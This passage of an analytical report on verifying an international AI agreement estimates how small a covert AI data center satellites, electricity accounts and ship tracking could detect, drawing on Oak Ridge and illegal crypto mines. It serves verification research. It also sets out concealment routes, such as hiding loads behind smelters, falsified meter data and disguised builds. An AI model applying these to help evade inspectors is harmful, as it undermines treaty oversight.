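Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs of a data center disappear at smaller sizes. They use equipment makers' designs and a US government survey of commercial buildings, again assuming 1 kW per H100e.

| Size of site | Heat to remove | Usual cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, and 43% of larger ones |
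| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% have packaged air conditioning |

A 10 MW site fits into a building of about 2,000 m², and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual. A 1 MW site uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW data center fits into a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like a shop's air conditioning.

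The percentages explain why satellites would miss a 1 MW site better than they explain why satellites would find a 10 MW one. Cooling towers on small buildings are about as common as central chillers on buildings in general, so rarity alone cannot account for the difference. The equipment at the two sites must also look different. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the towers at a 10 MW site stand on the ground in tall arrays, unlike the smaller packages on other buildings' roofs, and that this type of equipment is only economic above 5 to 10 MW. The detection threshold therefore depends partly on which equipment is currently cheapest, so it could change.

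Some ordinary data centers above 10 MW already lack the main sign, obvious fans outside the building. Amazon's standard building has none, yet Epoch AI reports that it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs. If each chip draws 0.5 kW, and we multiply by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 to include the rest of the hardware, 20,000 chips need about 17 MW. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as racks use more power. For now, its analysts recognize these buildings mainly from having seen similar ones. After reading in the news that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they identified the new site by comparing it with one in Indiana.

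### What a perfect score on a few sites can prove

The 10 MW figure is based on a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

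Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites, and the perfect score means little without it. If the classifier finds each large site with probability p, it finds all n of them with probability p^n. At 95% confidence, the lowest detection rate compatible with a perfect score is therefore p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Large sites in the test, all found | Lowest detection rate compatible with the result |
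|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To show that it meets Parshall's standard of a 95% probability of detection, the classifier would have had to find 59 sites out of 59. If it had found all the sites in a sample of only ten, it might still miss one large site in four.

The failures are equally weak evidence, because missing all four small sites is compatible with a detection rate of up to 53% for sites of that size. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that gap, or higher if the smallest of the large sites was well above 10 MW.

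A bigger sample would not remove all the doubt, because a test can only include data centers that somebody has already located, and those are probably the conspicuous ones. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that a more thorough effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. The 10 MW figure is a fair central estimate for recognizing an undisguised site, but the true value could easily be 5 MW or 20 MW.

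### False alarms in a nationwide search

Monitors who search a whole country also have to rule out buildings that their software wrongly flags. If they scan five million commercial buildings, slightly fewer than the United States has, and the software is wrong about 0.1% of them, they get 5,000 false alarms. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the whole world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, probably an undercount because their data lacked many company-owned and Chinese facilities. Even if all 1,325 were in this one country and the software found every one, about four out of five flagged buildings would be something else. In a search for a single hidden site, at most one of the roughly 5,000 flagged buildings would be the right one.

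An error rate of 0.1% would also be hard to demonstrate. By the same arithmetic as before, a classifier would have to check about 3,000 ordinary buildings without a single false alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten report no false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier. A simple rule such as "flag every building with a cooling tower" would raise false alarms about thirty times as often and produce some 150,000 candidates.

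Newer image models are better than older ones but still make many mistakes. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 18,756 satellite images of airports, power plants, data centers and other infrastructure. The images were free and had 10 m pixels. The best model's F1 score on data centers was 77.6%. F1 combines the share of real data centers that a model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. If the two shares are equal, the model misses more than a fifth of the data centers, and more than a fifth of its identifications are wrong.

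A search would be harder than this test because the model would also have to rule out other kinds of buildings. Each test image had a piece of infrastructure at its center, and the model only had to decide which type it was, so the score doesn't measure how often it would mistake a shopping mall for a data center. But monitors could buy more detailed images than the ones in the test, whose 10 m pixels are far too coarse to show cooling fans, and this could make a search easier.

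Monitors could afford detailed images of a short list of buildings. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, images of 5,000 buildings would cost $5 million, and analysts would need 2,500 hours to check them at half an hour per building, which is little for an international agreement. But at $15 per square kilometer, about the lowest commercial price, a single set of high-resolution images of a whole country the size of China would cost more than $140 million. Monitors would therefore do better to start with the free images and buy detailed ones only for the buildings that look suspicious.

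Buildings that still look suspicious after the second look are hard to identify. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centers from other kinds, and that even telling data centers from other industrial buildings may be difficult. Cryptocurrency mines can also be mistaken for AI data centers because they too are full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government count of 137 such mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW. They recommend using satellites as a first filter, then narrowing the list with other evidence, such as electricity records.

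### What thermal images add

Thermal cameras can often show whether cooling equipment seen in an ordinary photograph is running. SatVu (2025), a British company that operates thermal satellites, released a 3.5 m resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows heat at the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu says it makes clear which parts of the facility are active and which are dormant. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, reports that the town is home to Riot Platforms' mine, which uses 700 MW, and that SatVu's first satellite probably took the picture in 2023, before the satellite failed that December.

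SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026. It has the same resolution and, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, takes images by day and by night. Night images could remove many false alarms, because offices and shops use less cooling after dark. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may be recognizable because its chips and cooling run constantly, which keeps its temperature within a narrow range all day.

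The Rockdale mine trains no models but is as hot as an AI data center of the same power would be, so heat alone does not show which of the two a site is. SatVu also does not convert the heat into megawatts. Because the mine draws seventy times as much power as a 10 MW site, the picture is weak evidence of how small a site the camera could pick out.

A rough calculation suggests that satellites should be able to detect a 10 MW site. A 2,000 m² building using that much power would give off 5 kW of heat per square meter, about five times the strength of the midday sun, and would cover around 160 pixels. A 0.1 MW container would cover two or three pixels. However, the camera would detect only part of the heat, because much of it leaves as warm air or water vapor and does little to warm the surfaces in view.

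### Catching a site during construction

Construction disturbs a large area of ground, so even coarse images can show it. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that the company Khazna announced in October 2024. An image from May 2024 already showed two fenced construction yards. By mid-October, the site's outline was visible in free images with 10 m pixels, and by November 2025 the roof was well advanced. Monitors would have had about 18 months to notice the work before the building was finished.

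Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but one of the images, taken early that month, shows that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August.

Pictures of equipment were just as useful in Memphis, where the Federation of American Scientists studied xAI's first site. The local utility had published the capacity of one new substation as 150 MW. A second substation of similar size nearby suggested another 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been seeking permits for only 15. By October, a satellite image showed 12 turbines.

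In both places, however, the analyst knew where to look. The yards at Ajman could have belonged to almost any large building. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that optical images are suitable for finding even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic. This is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's view that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW. The disagreement is partly about resources, since a researcher who buys single images cannot do what a state with its own satellites can. Settling it would require a test in which somebody searched a whole country for sites at unknown locations, and neither publication reports one.

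Comparing images from different dates would narrow the search. A site full of recent AI chips needs recent cooling and power equipment, so monitors could ignore buildings that have not changed for years. If 5% of the five million buildings were new or had new equipment outside, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 250 false alarms instead of 5,000. Monitors would have to repeat the comparison every month or two, because a builder in a hurry can finish a data center within months, as xAI did in Memphis.

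### What public trackers have found and missed

In November 2025, the sites in Epoch AI's public database held about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, as 404 Media reported. The share reached 44% in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the group's estimate for December 3 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage tripled in 13 months because Epoch AI expanded its research, without needing a great advance in satellites. The low share in 2025 therefore did not show that satellites miss most data centers.

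Some of the remaining gap is deliberate, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, when Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, it had already traced 78% of the total to the companies that owned them. So researchers knew who owned most of the chips outside the database, but had not yet worked out where those chips were.

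Yet the higher coverage is weak evidence that satellites could find a secret site. Epoch AI usually learns about a data center from company announcements, news, other databases or social media, and then uses images to confirm and measure it. A secret site would probably appear in none of these sources. Epoch AI's researchers came closest to an unaided discovery when they were looking for a Meta building in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, and noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. But they were searching an area where they already expected a data center.

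Coverage is thinnest for small sites and for China. The 96 sites that Epoch AI listed in late November 2026 average 157 MW of IT power, and the group acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then listed were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Researchers have fewer permits and local news stories from China to help them find sites. Satellites can photograph sites in China just as well as sites in the United States, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

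Monitors searching for an undeclared site could probably recognize an undisguised one of 10 MW if something drew their attention to it. For a first nationwide search with satellite images alone, it is safer to assume that the smallest site they could find is 50 MW, because the Federation of American Scientists expects a large footprint and distinctive equipment from roughly that size up.

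## How large a hidden load an electricity supply can carry

A site that satellites overlook still needs electricity. It can draw on the public grid under its own name, share the supply of a larger user, or generate its own power. Each option leaves traces that grow with the size of the site. These traces limit one undeclared site in a large industrial country to an estimated load of roughly 200 MW, with a range of about 100 to 300 MW.

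### What a grid's accounts can show

Grids store very little energy, so whatever the power stations send out has to go somewhere at once. Over any period the accounts must balance:

generation + imports = metered use + exports + losses + unmetered use

Losses are mostly heat from wires and transformers, and engineers can calculate them approximately. Utilities use this energy balance to look for theft. They subtract everything they can account for from the electricity supplied and treat the remainder as electricity taken without a meter.

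A whole country's electricity balance is too coarse to reveal one data center. Parshall cites a British estimate that distribution losses are about 5% of the electricity supplied, with an uncertainty of 0.15–0.3% of supply. On a grid with an average load of 100 GW, that uncertainty is 150–300 MW. National figures do show the combined effect of many hidden loads. In Kazakhstan, a deputy energy minister blamed cryptocurrency mining for an 8% rise in demand in 2021, compared with the usual 1–2% (Fortune, November 2021). But the illegal miners that authorities in the Chinese province of Jiangsu found that year used only 0.01% of the province's electricity (Fortune, October 2021), or about 11 MW in total by Parshall's figures. The authorities found them through their internet traffic.

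The balance is much more sensitive closer to the load. Power leaves the large stations on transmission lines, which carry from tens of megawatts to more than 1 GW. Distribution substations split it into feeders of roughly 6 MW each. A 100 MW site would need the power of 16 feeders, so it has to connect to the high-voltage network. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty behind Parshall's analysis, mentions large transmission lines as an example of the special infrastructure such facilities need. The meters where regional grids meet are accurate to between 0.1% and 0.5%, or 1–5 MW on a line that carries 1 GW. An unmetered load of 100 MW would be at least 20 times that error, so an honest grid operator could hardly miss it.

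Electricity theft in British Columbia shows how much power many small users can take unnoticed, but not how much one large user can. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 GWh a year, an average of 97 MW. This was 1.6% of what the utility BC Hydro sold and about a seventh of its recorded losses. Parshall estimates that the theft was spread over some 4,000 sites of about 24 kW each, so no single line carried a conspicuous excess. The number of sites is uncertain because it comes from police records of how many lamps growers used. Counting fans and cooling as well would reduce it to between 1,200 and 1,700 larger sites, but the theft would still be divided among many small users.

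An energy balance also reveals only electricity that nobody has paid for. If a hidden site has its own meter and pays its bills, it adds the same amount to the electricity supplied and the electricity billed. It does appear in the utility's records, as a very large customer with an unusually steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, so a steady load alone does not identify a data center. The draft treaty's solution is to inspect any facility whose power use looks anomalous. This should work well for customers above 100 MW, because there are few of them.

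### Hiding behind a larger user

A site can avoid both problems if it draws its power through the meter of a host. The utility then sees one industrial customer that pays for everything. Monitors would have to notice that the host uses more electricity than its business requires. Parshall assumes that they would notice a hidden load of more than a fifth of the host's own:

largest hidden load = host's average load ÷ 5

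Parshall applies this rule to a single site that could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP within two years. That would take about 20,000 H100s running continuously with 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The chips and cooling equipment would draw 32 MW on average and cover at least 5,000 m², so the host would have to average about 160 MW. Parshall estimates that on the order of fifty industrial sites in the United States average 150 MW or more, and that about half of them generate their own power. The fifty or so sites are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters, chlor-alkali plants (which make chlorine by electrolysis) and chip factories, all in heavily documented industries.

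The count leaves out data centers and cryptocurrency mines, on the assumption that the agreement would require their owners to declare them. If the agreement covered only AI chips, the count would have to include the mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American mines of up to 500 MW, and such a mine would already have power lines, cooling and rows of computers.

Fifty hosts are few enough to inspect. If inspectors always recognize a hidden site when they visit its host, they need to visit 48 of the hosts in two years to have a 95% chance of finding it. If they recognize it only half the time, Parshall's method requires 4.4 rounds of visits, or about 220 in total. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it treats repeat visits as independent. By comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make around 30,000 visits a year.

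The factor of five is an assumption, and Parshall's own test suggests that it overstates how well monitors can detect a hidden load. The test added a simulated constant load to the records of 804 real meters and flagged every meter whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20% for six months. It should have caught every hidden load larger than a fifth of its host's, but it missed 17–26% of them. In some groups of meters whose own load was three to five times the hidden one, it missed more than half, because a host's consumption varies between seasons and years. Some of those groups had fewer than ten meters, and the sample was mostly university and public buildings, with only six industrial meters. A smelter's load is probably steadier than a campus's, and a better method would catch more. The right factor for a large industrial host could therefore be three or ten.

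### Hosts for 100 and 200 MW

With a factor of five, a 100 MW site needs a 500 MW host and a 200 MW site needs a 1,000 MW host. Parshall does not count American sites of those sizes, but the counts for smaller hosts follow a regular pattern. About 235,000 sites average more than 0.13 MW. Parshall's inspection figures imply that about 690 average more than 16 MW, and about fifty average more than 150 MW. One formula fits all three counts to within a few percent:

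number of US sites ≈ 50 × (150 ÷ load in MW)^1.2

Each doubling of the load thus removes a little over half of the remaining sites. The table extends the formula to larger hosts and shows the effect of changing the factor.

| Hidden site | Hosts if the factor is 3 | Hosts if the factor is 5 | Hosts if the factor is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 MW | 85 (above 96 MW) | 46 (above 160 MW) | 20 (above 320 MW) |
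| 100 MW | 22 (above 300 MW) | 12 (above 500 MW) | 5 (above 1,000 MW) |
| 200 MW | 9 (above 600 MW) | 5 (above 1,000 MW) | 2 (above 2,000 MW) |

The entries for hosts far above 150 MW are probably too high, because a formula of this kind never reaches zero, but real factories have a maximum size. The United States may have only a handful of 500 MW hosts and one or two of 1,000 MW, or none.

The choice of factor affects how much one host can hide more than whether a host exists. A 500 MW smelter could hide 167 MW with a factor of three, 100 MW with five, or 50 MW with ten. Inspectors would have few sites to check in every case, since the largest entry in the table is 85 sites.

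China has many more large hosts, mainly because it makes more than half of the world's aluminum. Smelting a tonne takes about 14 megawatt-hours (MWh), so a 500 MW smelter produces roughly 310,000 tonnes a year. China caps its smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes, enough for at most 140 smelters of that size or 70 of 1,000 MW. World output of about 73 million tonnes would allow at most 230 smelters of 500 MW or 115 of 1,000 MW. The true numbers must be lower because many smelters are smaller, but steelworks, refineries and chemical plants would add other hosts. In China, a shortage of hosts would therefore not prevent a state from hiding a 100 MW site, and probably not a 200 MW one. An agreement that gave inspectors access to every industrial site above 500 MW would remove most of this advantage and would require a few hundred visits at most.

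### When the state owns the meters

Parshall's results assume that data from the grid and customers' meters are trustworthy, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a cheating company. In an agreement between rival states, however, the government itself may be cheating, and it can tell its utilities what to report. The draft treaty argues that electricity data are easier to share than other intelligence because they are less sensitive, but a state can share false data just as easily.

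Dishonest electricity suppliers in Kazakhstan apparently kept around 50 MW out of the official accounts for two years without the state's help, although the load was divided among several cryptocurrency mines. Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* reports that power companies in the east of the country secretly sold the mines electricity meant for households. Investigators gave the amount as more than 50 MWh, a figure that The Diplomat (2025) repeats and equates with the consumption of a city of 50,000 to 70,000 people. This must be a mistake for 50 MW, because the scheme earned 9 billion tenge. That works out to about 10 tenge per kilowatt-hour for 50 MW over two years, a plausible price for electricity, but 180,000 tenge per kilowatt-hour for 50 MWh.

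Outsiders who cannot trust the meters have to reconstruct a host's consumption from other evidence:

- **Transmission lines.** The lines and substations that serve a site indicate the most it could draw, but a hidden load can fit within the host's spare capacity.
- **Fuel and emissions.** A coal-fired power station burns about 1,000 tonnes of coal a day to supply 100 MW. This would be obvious at a small plant built for the hidden site. At a 2,000 MW station it is 5% of the total, which outsiders could easily mistake for normal variation.
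- **Production.** If a 500 MW smelter diverts 100 MW, it makes about 63,000 tonnes less aluminum a year. The state can falsify its production statistics, but not the customs records of the countries that sell it raw materials or buy its metal.
- **Equipment.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends asking the suppliers of data center components for their records, along with inspections and infrared images. Cooling equipment is especially useful at a smelter, which lets most of its heat out through the roof and has no need for rows of chillers.

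The production evidence can reveal a hidden load only if the host gives up some of its own power. If the state expands the supply instead, the host can make as much as before, and outsiders have to find the extra electricity. No ratio limits the load that a sham factory making nothing can hide, but such a factory also has no products, raw materials or customers to support its cover story.

Neither Parshall nor Koopmanschap and Barten measure how accurately outsiders could estimate a host's electricity consumption. If outsiders could estimate it only to within a third, a host could mask a hidden load one third the size of its own, so its load would need to be three times the hidden load instead of five times. That seems the safer assumption about a state that controls its own meters. It raises the limit for a 500 MW host from 100 MW to 167 MW, and for a 1,000 MW host from 200 MW to 333 MW.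 A 1,000 MW host would be one of the largest industrial sites in the world, and monitors would probably examine those sites first.

### Power generated on site

A site that generates its own electricity needs no host and doesn't appear on any utility's meter. Parshall's analysis leaves out off-grid generation. Scher and Thiergart illustrate the possible scale with the US Navy, which has at least 100 reactors with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. They conclude that covertly setting up hundreds of megawatts would be difficult for a state but seems feasible.

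That conclusion is about a training run spread over many clusters of about 6 MW each, not one large site. The comparison with naval reactors shows that self-contained power plants of this size exist, but not that anyone could keep one secret on land. A reactor at sea can release its heat into the water.

Generating power on site does not raise the limit much further, mainly because of heat. A power plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity gives off 200 MW of waste heat for every 100 MW it supplies, and the data center gives off another 100 MW. A self-powered site therefore releases about three times as much heat as a grid-powered site of the same size, which makes it easier for satellites to find. The plant also needs either regular fuel deliveries or a reactor, and a reactor would bring in nuclear inspectors.

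A host that has its own power station combines the two methods. Parshall notes that it could free 32 MW by selling less electricity to the grid or by making less of its product, and says self-generation moves the evidence "into the plant's energy balance." Grid operators meter electricity sales to settle payments, and power stations in the United States report their output every month. Lower production of the host's goods shows up in industry statistics.

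The 200 MW limit for electricity is a judgment based on these figures. A typical large host could conceal 100–170 MW, depending on who controls the meters. The very largest hosts might conceal about 300 MW, which is roughly the upper end of the comparison with naval reactors. These figures are all well above the 10–50 MW that satellites can find at an undisguised site, so electricity becomes the tighter constraint only if a state has disguised the building and its cooling very well.

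### What discovered loads can prove

The hidden loads that authorities have found are much smaller than 200 MW. In May 2026, Venezuelan authorities raided an illegal bitcoin mine in an industrial zone of Maracay and seized about 4,000 machines. The mine was using 8–10 MW, according to *Venezuela Cracks Down on Illegal Bitcoin Mining Operations* (Miller, 2026). In Dagestan, Russia, a mine of about 1 MW was among the largest that the power company found, according to Caucasus Watch's *Russian Power Company Reveals Illegal Activities of Cryptocurrency Mining Farms in Dagestan*. Illegal mines across the North Caucasus together used about 300 MW, a Russian deputy energy minister told TASS. Power companies there identify mines from their load profiles and, with the help of mobile operators, from how often the mines send requests over the internet.

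Kazakhstan's mines seem to have been larger, although the official figures conflict. In one three-day operation, inspectors shut down 34 illegal mines with a total of 202 MW, or about 6 MW each (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*). Parshall cites another Kazakh agency, which stopped 106 mines and reported that daily consumption fell by 600 MWh, or only about 0.24 MW per mine. But the agency also seized 67,000 machines, which at a typical 3.3 kW each would draw about 220 MW, or 2 MW per mine, so the 600 MWh figure is probably too low.

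A list of raids can't establish that nobody can hide more than 10 MW, because it includes only the sites that authorities found. The 34 illegal mines that Kazakh inspectors found could have been 90% of those in the area, in which case they missed about four, or 10%, in which case they missed about 300.

Separating the two requires an independent estimate of the total, which exists for a few of the cases. BC Hydro recorded between 430 and 594 thefts a year from 2006 to 2010. Parshall compares this with the missing electricity and estimates that the utility caught perhaps a tenth of the stealing sites each year. After BC Hydro installed smart meters and compared the flow on each feeder with its customers' meter readings, theft fell by more than 80%. The feeder comparison came late, so most of the early improvement must have come from the smart meters and from analysis of individual meters and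 transformers. In Iran, officials seized 240,000 mining machines over three years, with a combined load of about 800 MW, and estimated that some 700,000 more were still running, which implies that they had found about a quarter of the total.

Bitcoin mining in China is a large load whose location is unclear. The government banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, but by the end of October 2025 the country again had 14% of the world's bitcoin mining, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Outsiders know this because miners have to connect to the bitcoin network. China's 14% would have used about 2 GW, given the worldwide computing rate for December 2025 and the power needed per unit of computing reported in Harper (2025), *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) notes that public data do not show where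 in China the machines are, although industry sources repeatedly mention Xinjiang.

Even the size of a crackdown is hard to establish from outside. Harper's sources said that miners in Xinjiang had taken as much as 1.3 GW offline within days, but Peña Gholam, in *Bitcoin Mining Recovers Quickly After China Crackdown Claims, Network Metrics Stay Strong*, attributes most of the drop in mining to power cuts during cold weather in North America. An AI training run would be harder to trace than Bitcoin mining because it does not have to join a public network. However, the Chinese total does not show how large individual mines are. Local officials may also tolerate the mines, and no foreign government has had much reason to search for them.

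The discovered cases are also a poor guide to the size of the sites that remain hidden. Almost all of them involved theft or the misuse of a cheap household tariff, as Parshall notes, so the utility was losing money and had a reason to investigate. A state hiding its own data center can pay for the electricity, which removes that reason. Larger sites are easier to notice, which suggests that few remain hidden, but their owners are also more likely to have help from inside the power company. The East Kazakhstan scheme, which had such help, supplied about five times as much power as the Maracay mine used and lasted two years.

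## What design studies and past secret plants show about hiding hundreds of megawatts

A state that works hard at concealment could probably hide a site in the low hundreds of megawatts instead of the tens, but mainly by misleading monitors about a building they can see. The case that it could keep a whole site of that size out of sight is much weaker. Nobody has publicly identified a covert AI data center of even 100 MW, so the evidence comes from a design study of an underwater cluster and from the secret nuclear plants of the last century, a few of which used as much electricity as such a data center would.

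### A cluster on the seabed

An underwater data center consists of sealed steel capsules on the seabed, cooled by seawater and connected to shore by a power and data cable. James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser examine in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* whether a state could use one to train a frontier model on 100,000 H100e. They estimate a load of about 150 MW, or 200 MW with denser hardware, which is close to the 128 to 189 MW that the same number of H100s would need on land.

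Power and cooling are the easy parts of building a large underwater data center. Submarine cables already carry around a gigawatt, and cooling took only 3% of the power at Microsoft's first test capsule. But nobody has built an underwater data center close to 200 MW. The largest comparable facility with a known load, which is off Shanghai and only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, so a 200 MW cluster would be 87 times as large. Teague and colleagues assume 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, which is more power per capsule than anyone has verifiably run underwater. Microsoft's second capsule, which spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, used 240 kW and had no AI chips.

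The main obstacle is maintenance. Technicians in a large cluster spend much of their time reseating network connectors, cleaning dust from optical fibers and replacing failed links, and they cannot do any of this inside a sealed capsule. Fewer than 1% of the servers in the Orkney capsule failed, about one-eighth of the rate on land, probably in part because Microsoft had filled it with dry nitrogen. But nitrogen does not prevent faults in optical connections, which may be the worst reliability problem in AI clusters.

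Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, or about 5,700 in a 120-day run. If every interruption permanently removed a server from use, the cluster would lose 45% of its 12,500 eight-chip servers during the run.

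The actual loss would be much smaller, because a restart fixes many interruptions. If one interruption in ten permanently disabled a server, the loss over 120 days would be under 5%, and a state could cover it with spare machines. The same rate would disable 28% of servers over two years, which is about the longest run that Parshall thinks worth starting under a strict agreement. Maintenance is therefore a much greater obstacle to a long covert run than to a short one. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could overcome it by spending a great deal of money and time, but that the project would make sense only if concealment mattered more than efficiency.

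### What monitors could notice at sea

Once such a cluster was running, it would be hard to find from above. Nearly all its electricity would end up as heat in the water, and the warming depends on how much water flows past to carry the heat away:

warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

Seawater absorbs about 4 million joules per cubic meter for each degree it warms. If a 200 MW cluster is 100 m wide, its heat mixes through the top 10 m of water, and the current flows at 0.17 m per second, the formula gives a warming of 0.3°C. Teague and colleagues take this as the largest warming that monitors would miss, because surface temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins. The table applies their formula to 200 MW under other conditions.

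| Conditions | Current (m/s) | Width (m) | Mixing depth (m) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact cluster at sea, summer | 0.17 | 100 | 10 | 0.3°C |
| Same, faster current | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.1°C |
| Wider cluster at sea, full mixing | 0.17 | 300 | 35 | 0.03°C |
| Lake, full mixing | 0.005 | 300 | 35 | 0.9°C |
| Lake, summer | 0.005 | 300 | 10 | 3.2°C |

A load of 66 MW would warm a lake by 0.3°C with full mixing, but in summer only 19 MW would be enough. Cooling with still water therefore does not raise the limit much above the load that satellites can find on land.

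The threshold of 0.3°C may be too high, because it is based on a single image. A cluster would warm the same patch of sea every day, while natural fluctuations come and go. If the fluctuations were independent from image to image, averaging 36 images would reduce a variation of 0.3°C to 0.05°C and might reveal a warming of 0.1°C. But a patch 100 m wide is only one pixel across in Landsat-8's thermal images, and the satellites that measure sea temperature best have much coarser pixels. HotSat-2's images are sharp enough, but it does not record the wavelengths needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

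Sound is only slightly more useful. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 km away. Territorial waters extend 22 km from the coast, so monitors would need the state's permission or would have to place sensors secretly. Ships, pumps and drilling platforms make the same hum. The estimate for the whole cluster is also lower than the one for a single offshore wind turbine.

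Detection is more likely during construction and servicing. Building the capsules requires the same skills as building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and the shipyards are large and well known. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched off its transmitter. A training run would also need repairs, which would keep bringing vessels back to the same place.

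These signs help only if someone is watching when they appear. Laying the cable is the most informative stage, but a state could do it before an agreement took effect or pass it off as part of an ordinary commercial project. Monitors would then depend on spotting servicing visits, and a short run with plenty of spare servers might need hardly any.

### Why sites on land are easier to hide

Teague and colleagues consider an underwater cluster comparatively unlikely because a state would have two easier options. Technicians could reach the machines in a mine or an excavated cavern, and the state could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. A site disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still. Its equipment would arrive in normal shipments, nobody would wonder why people were coming to work there, and building it would attract far less attention than a fleet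 of specialized ships.

They concede that both kinds of site may be easier to detect once built, but expect the advantage during construction to outweigh this. This ranking is a judgment, since they calculate the heat and electricity of a 200 MW site only at sea, not on land. An industrial site would still have to hide its power use within its host's. An underground site has to get rid of its heat, a problem the Soviet Union faced on a far larger scale in the 1950s.

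### Oak Ridge, a city with a secret purpose

The best-known secret site to use this much electricity was the complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. The enrichment methods of the time took a lot of power, and Kenneth Nichols, who commanded the site, later wrote that it had consumed one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States.

This is wrong by a factor of about 16, as Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* shows from wartime records. In August 1945, the peak month, all the plants together used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, which is an average of 269 MW over the month's 744 hours, or 0.9% of national generation. Nichols was probably thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplied the site. Oak Ridge could take up to 310 MW, about 12% of the TVA's generating capacity. One plant also had its own coal-fired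 power house, which the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* rates at 238 MW.

Oak Ridge was too large to hide. Its population reached 75,000 in 1945, making it the fifth-largest city in Tennessee, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*. The army kept only its purpose secret, and for less than three years, until the government announced it after the bombing of Hiroshima. Even the TVA's chairman did not know what the electricity was for, according to *TVA Goes to War*. A utility can therefore supply hundreds of megawatts to a disguised site without the utility's head knowing what the site does.

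The secrecy did not work against the Soviet Union, whose agents inside the bomb project included George Koval, who had worked at Oak Ridge. According to the Belfer Center's *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test*, Vladimir Putin honored Koval in 2007 for supplying the "recipe" for a mechanism in the first Soviet bomb. Oak Ridge is therefore a poor precedent for hiding a site from another state.

### Tomsk-7, hundreds of megawatts above ground

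The Soviet plants are better precedents because the United States spent years looking for them. The Soviet Union built its most sensitive nuclear facilities in ten closed cities, which did not appear on maps. One was Tomsk-7 in Siberia, founded in 1949. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, the CIA analyst Lowenhaupt recalls choosing targets there for the U-2 spy plane in 1957, when his usable evidence was three interviews and a fur hat.

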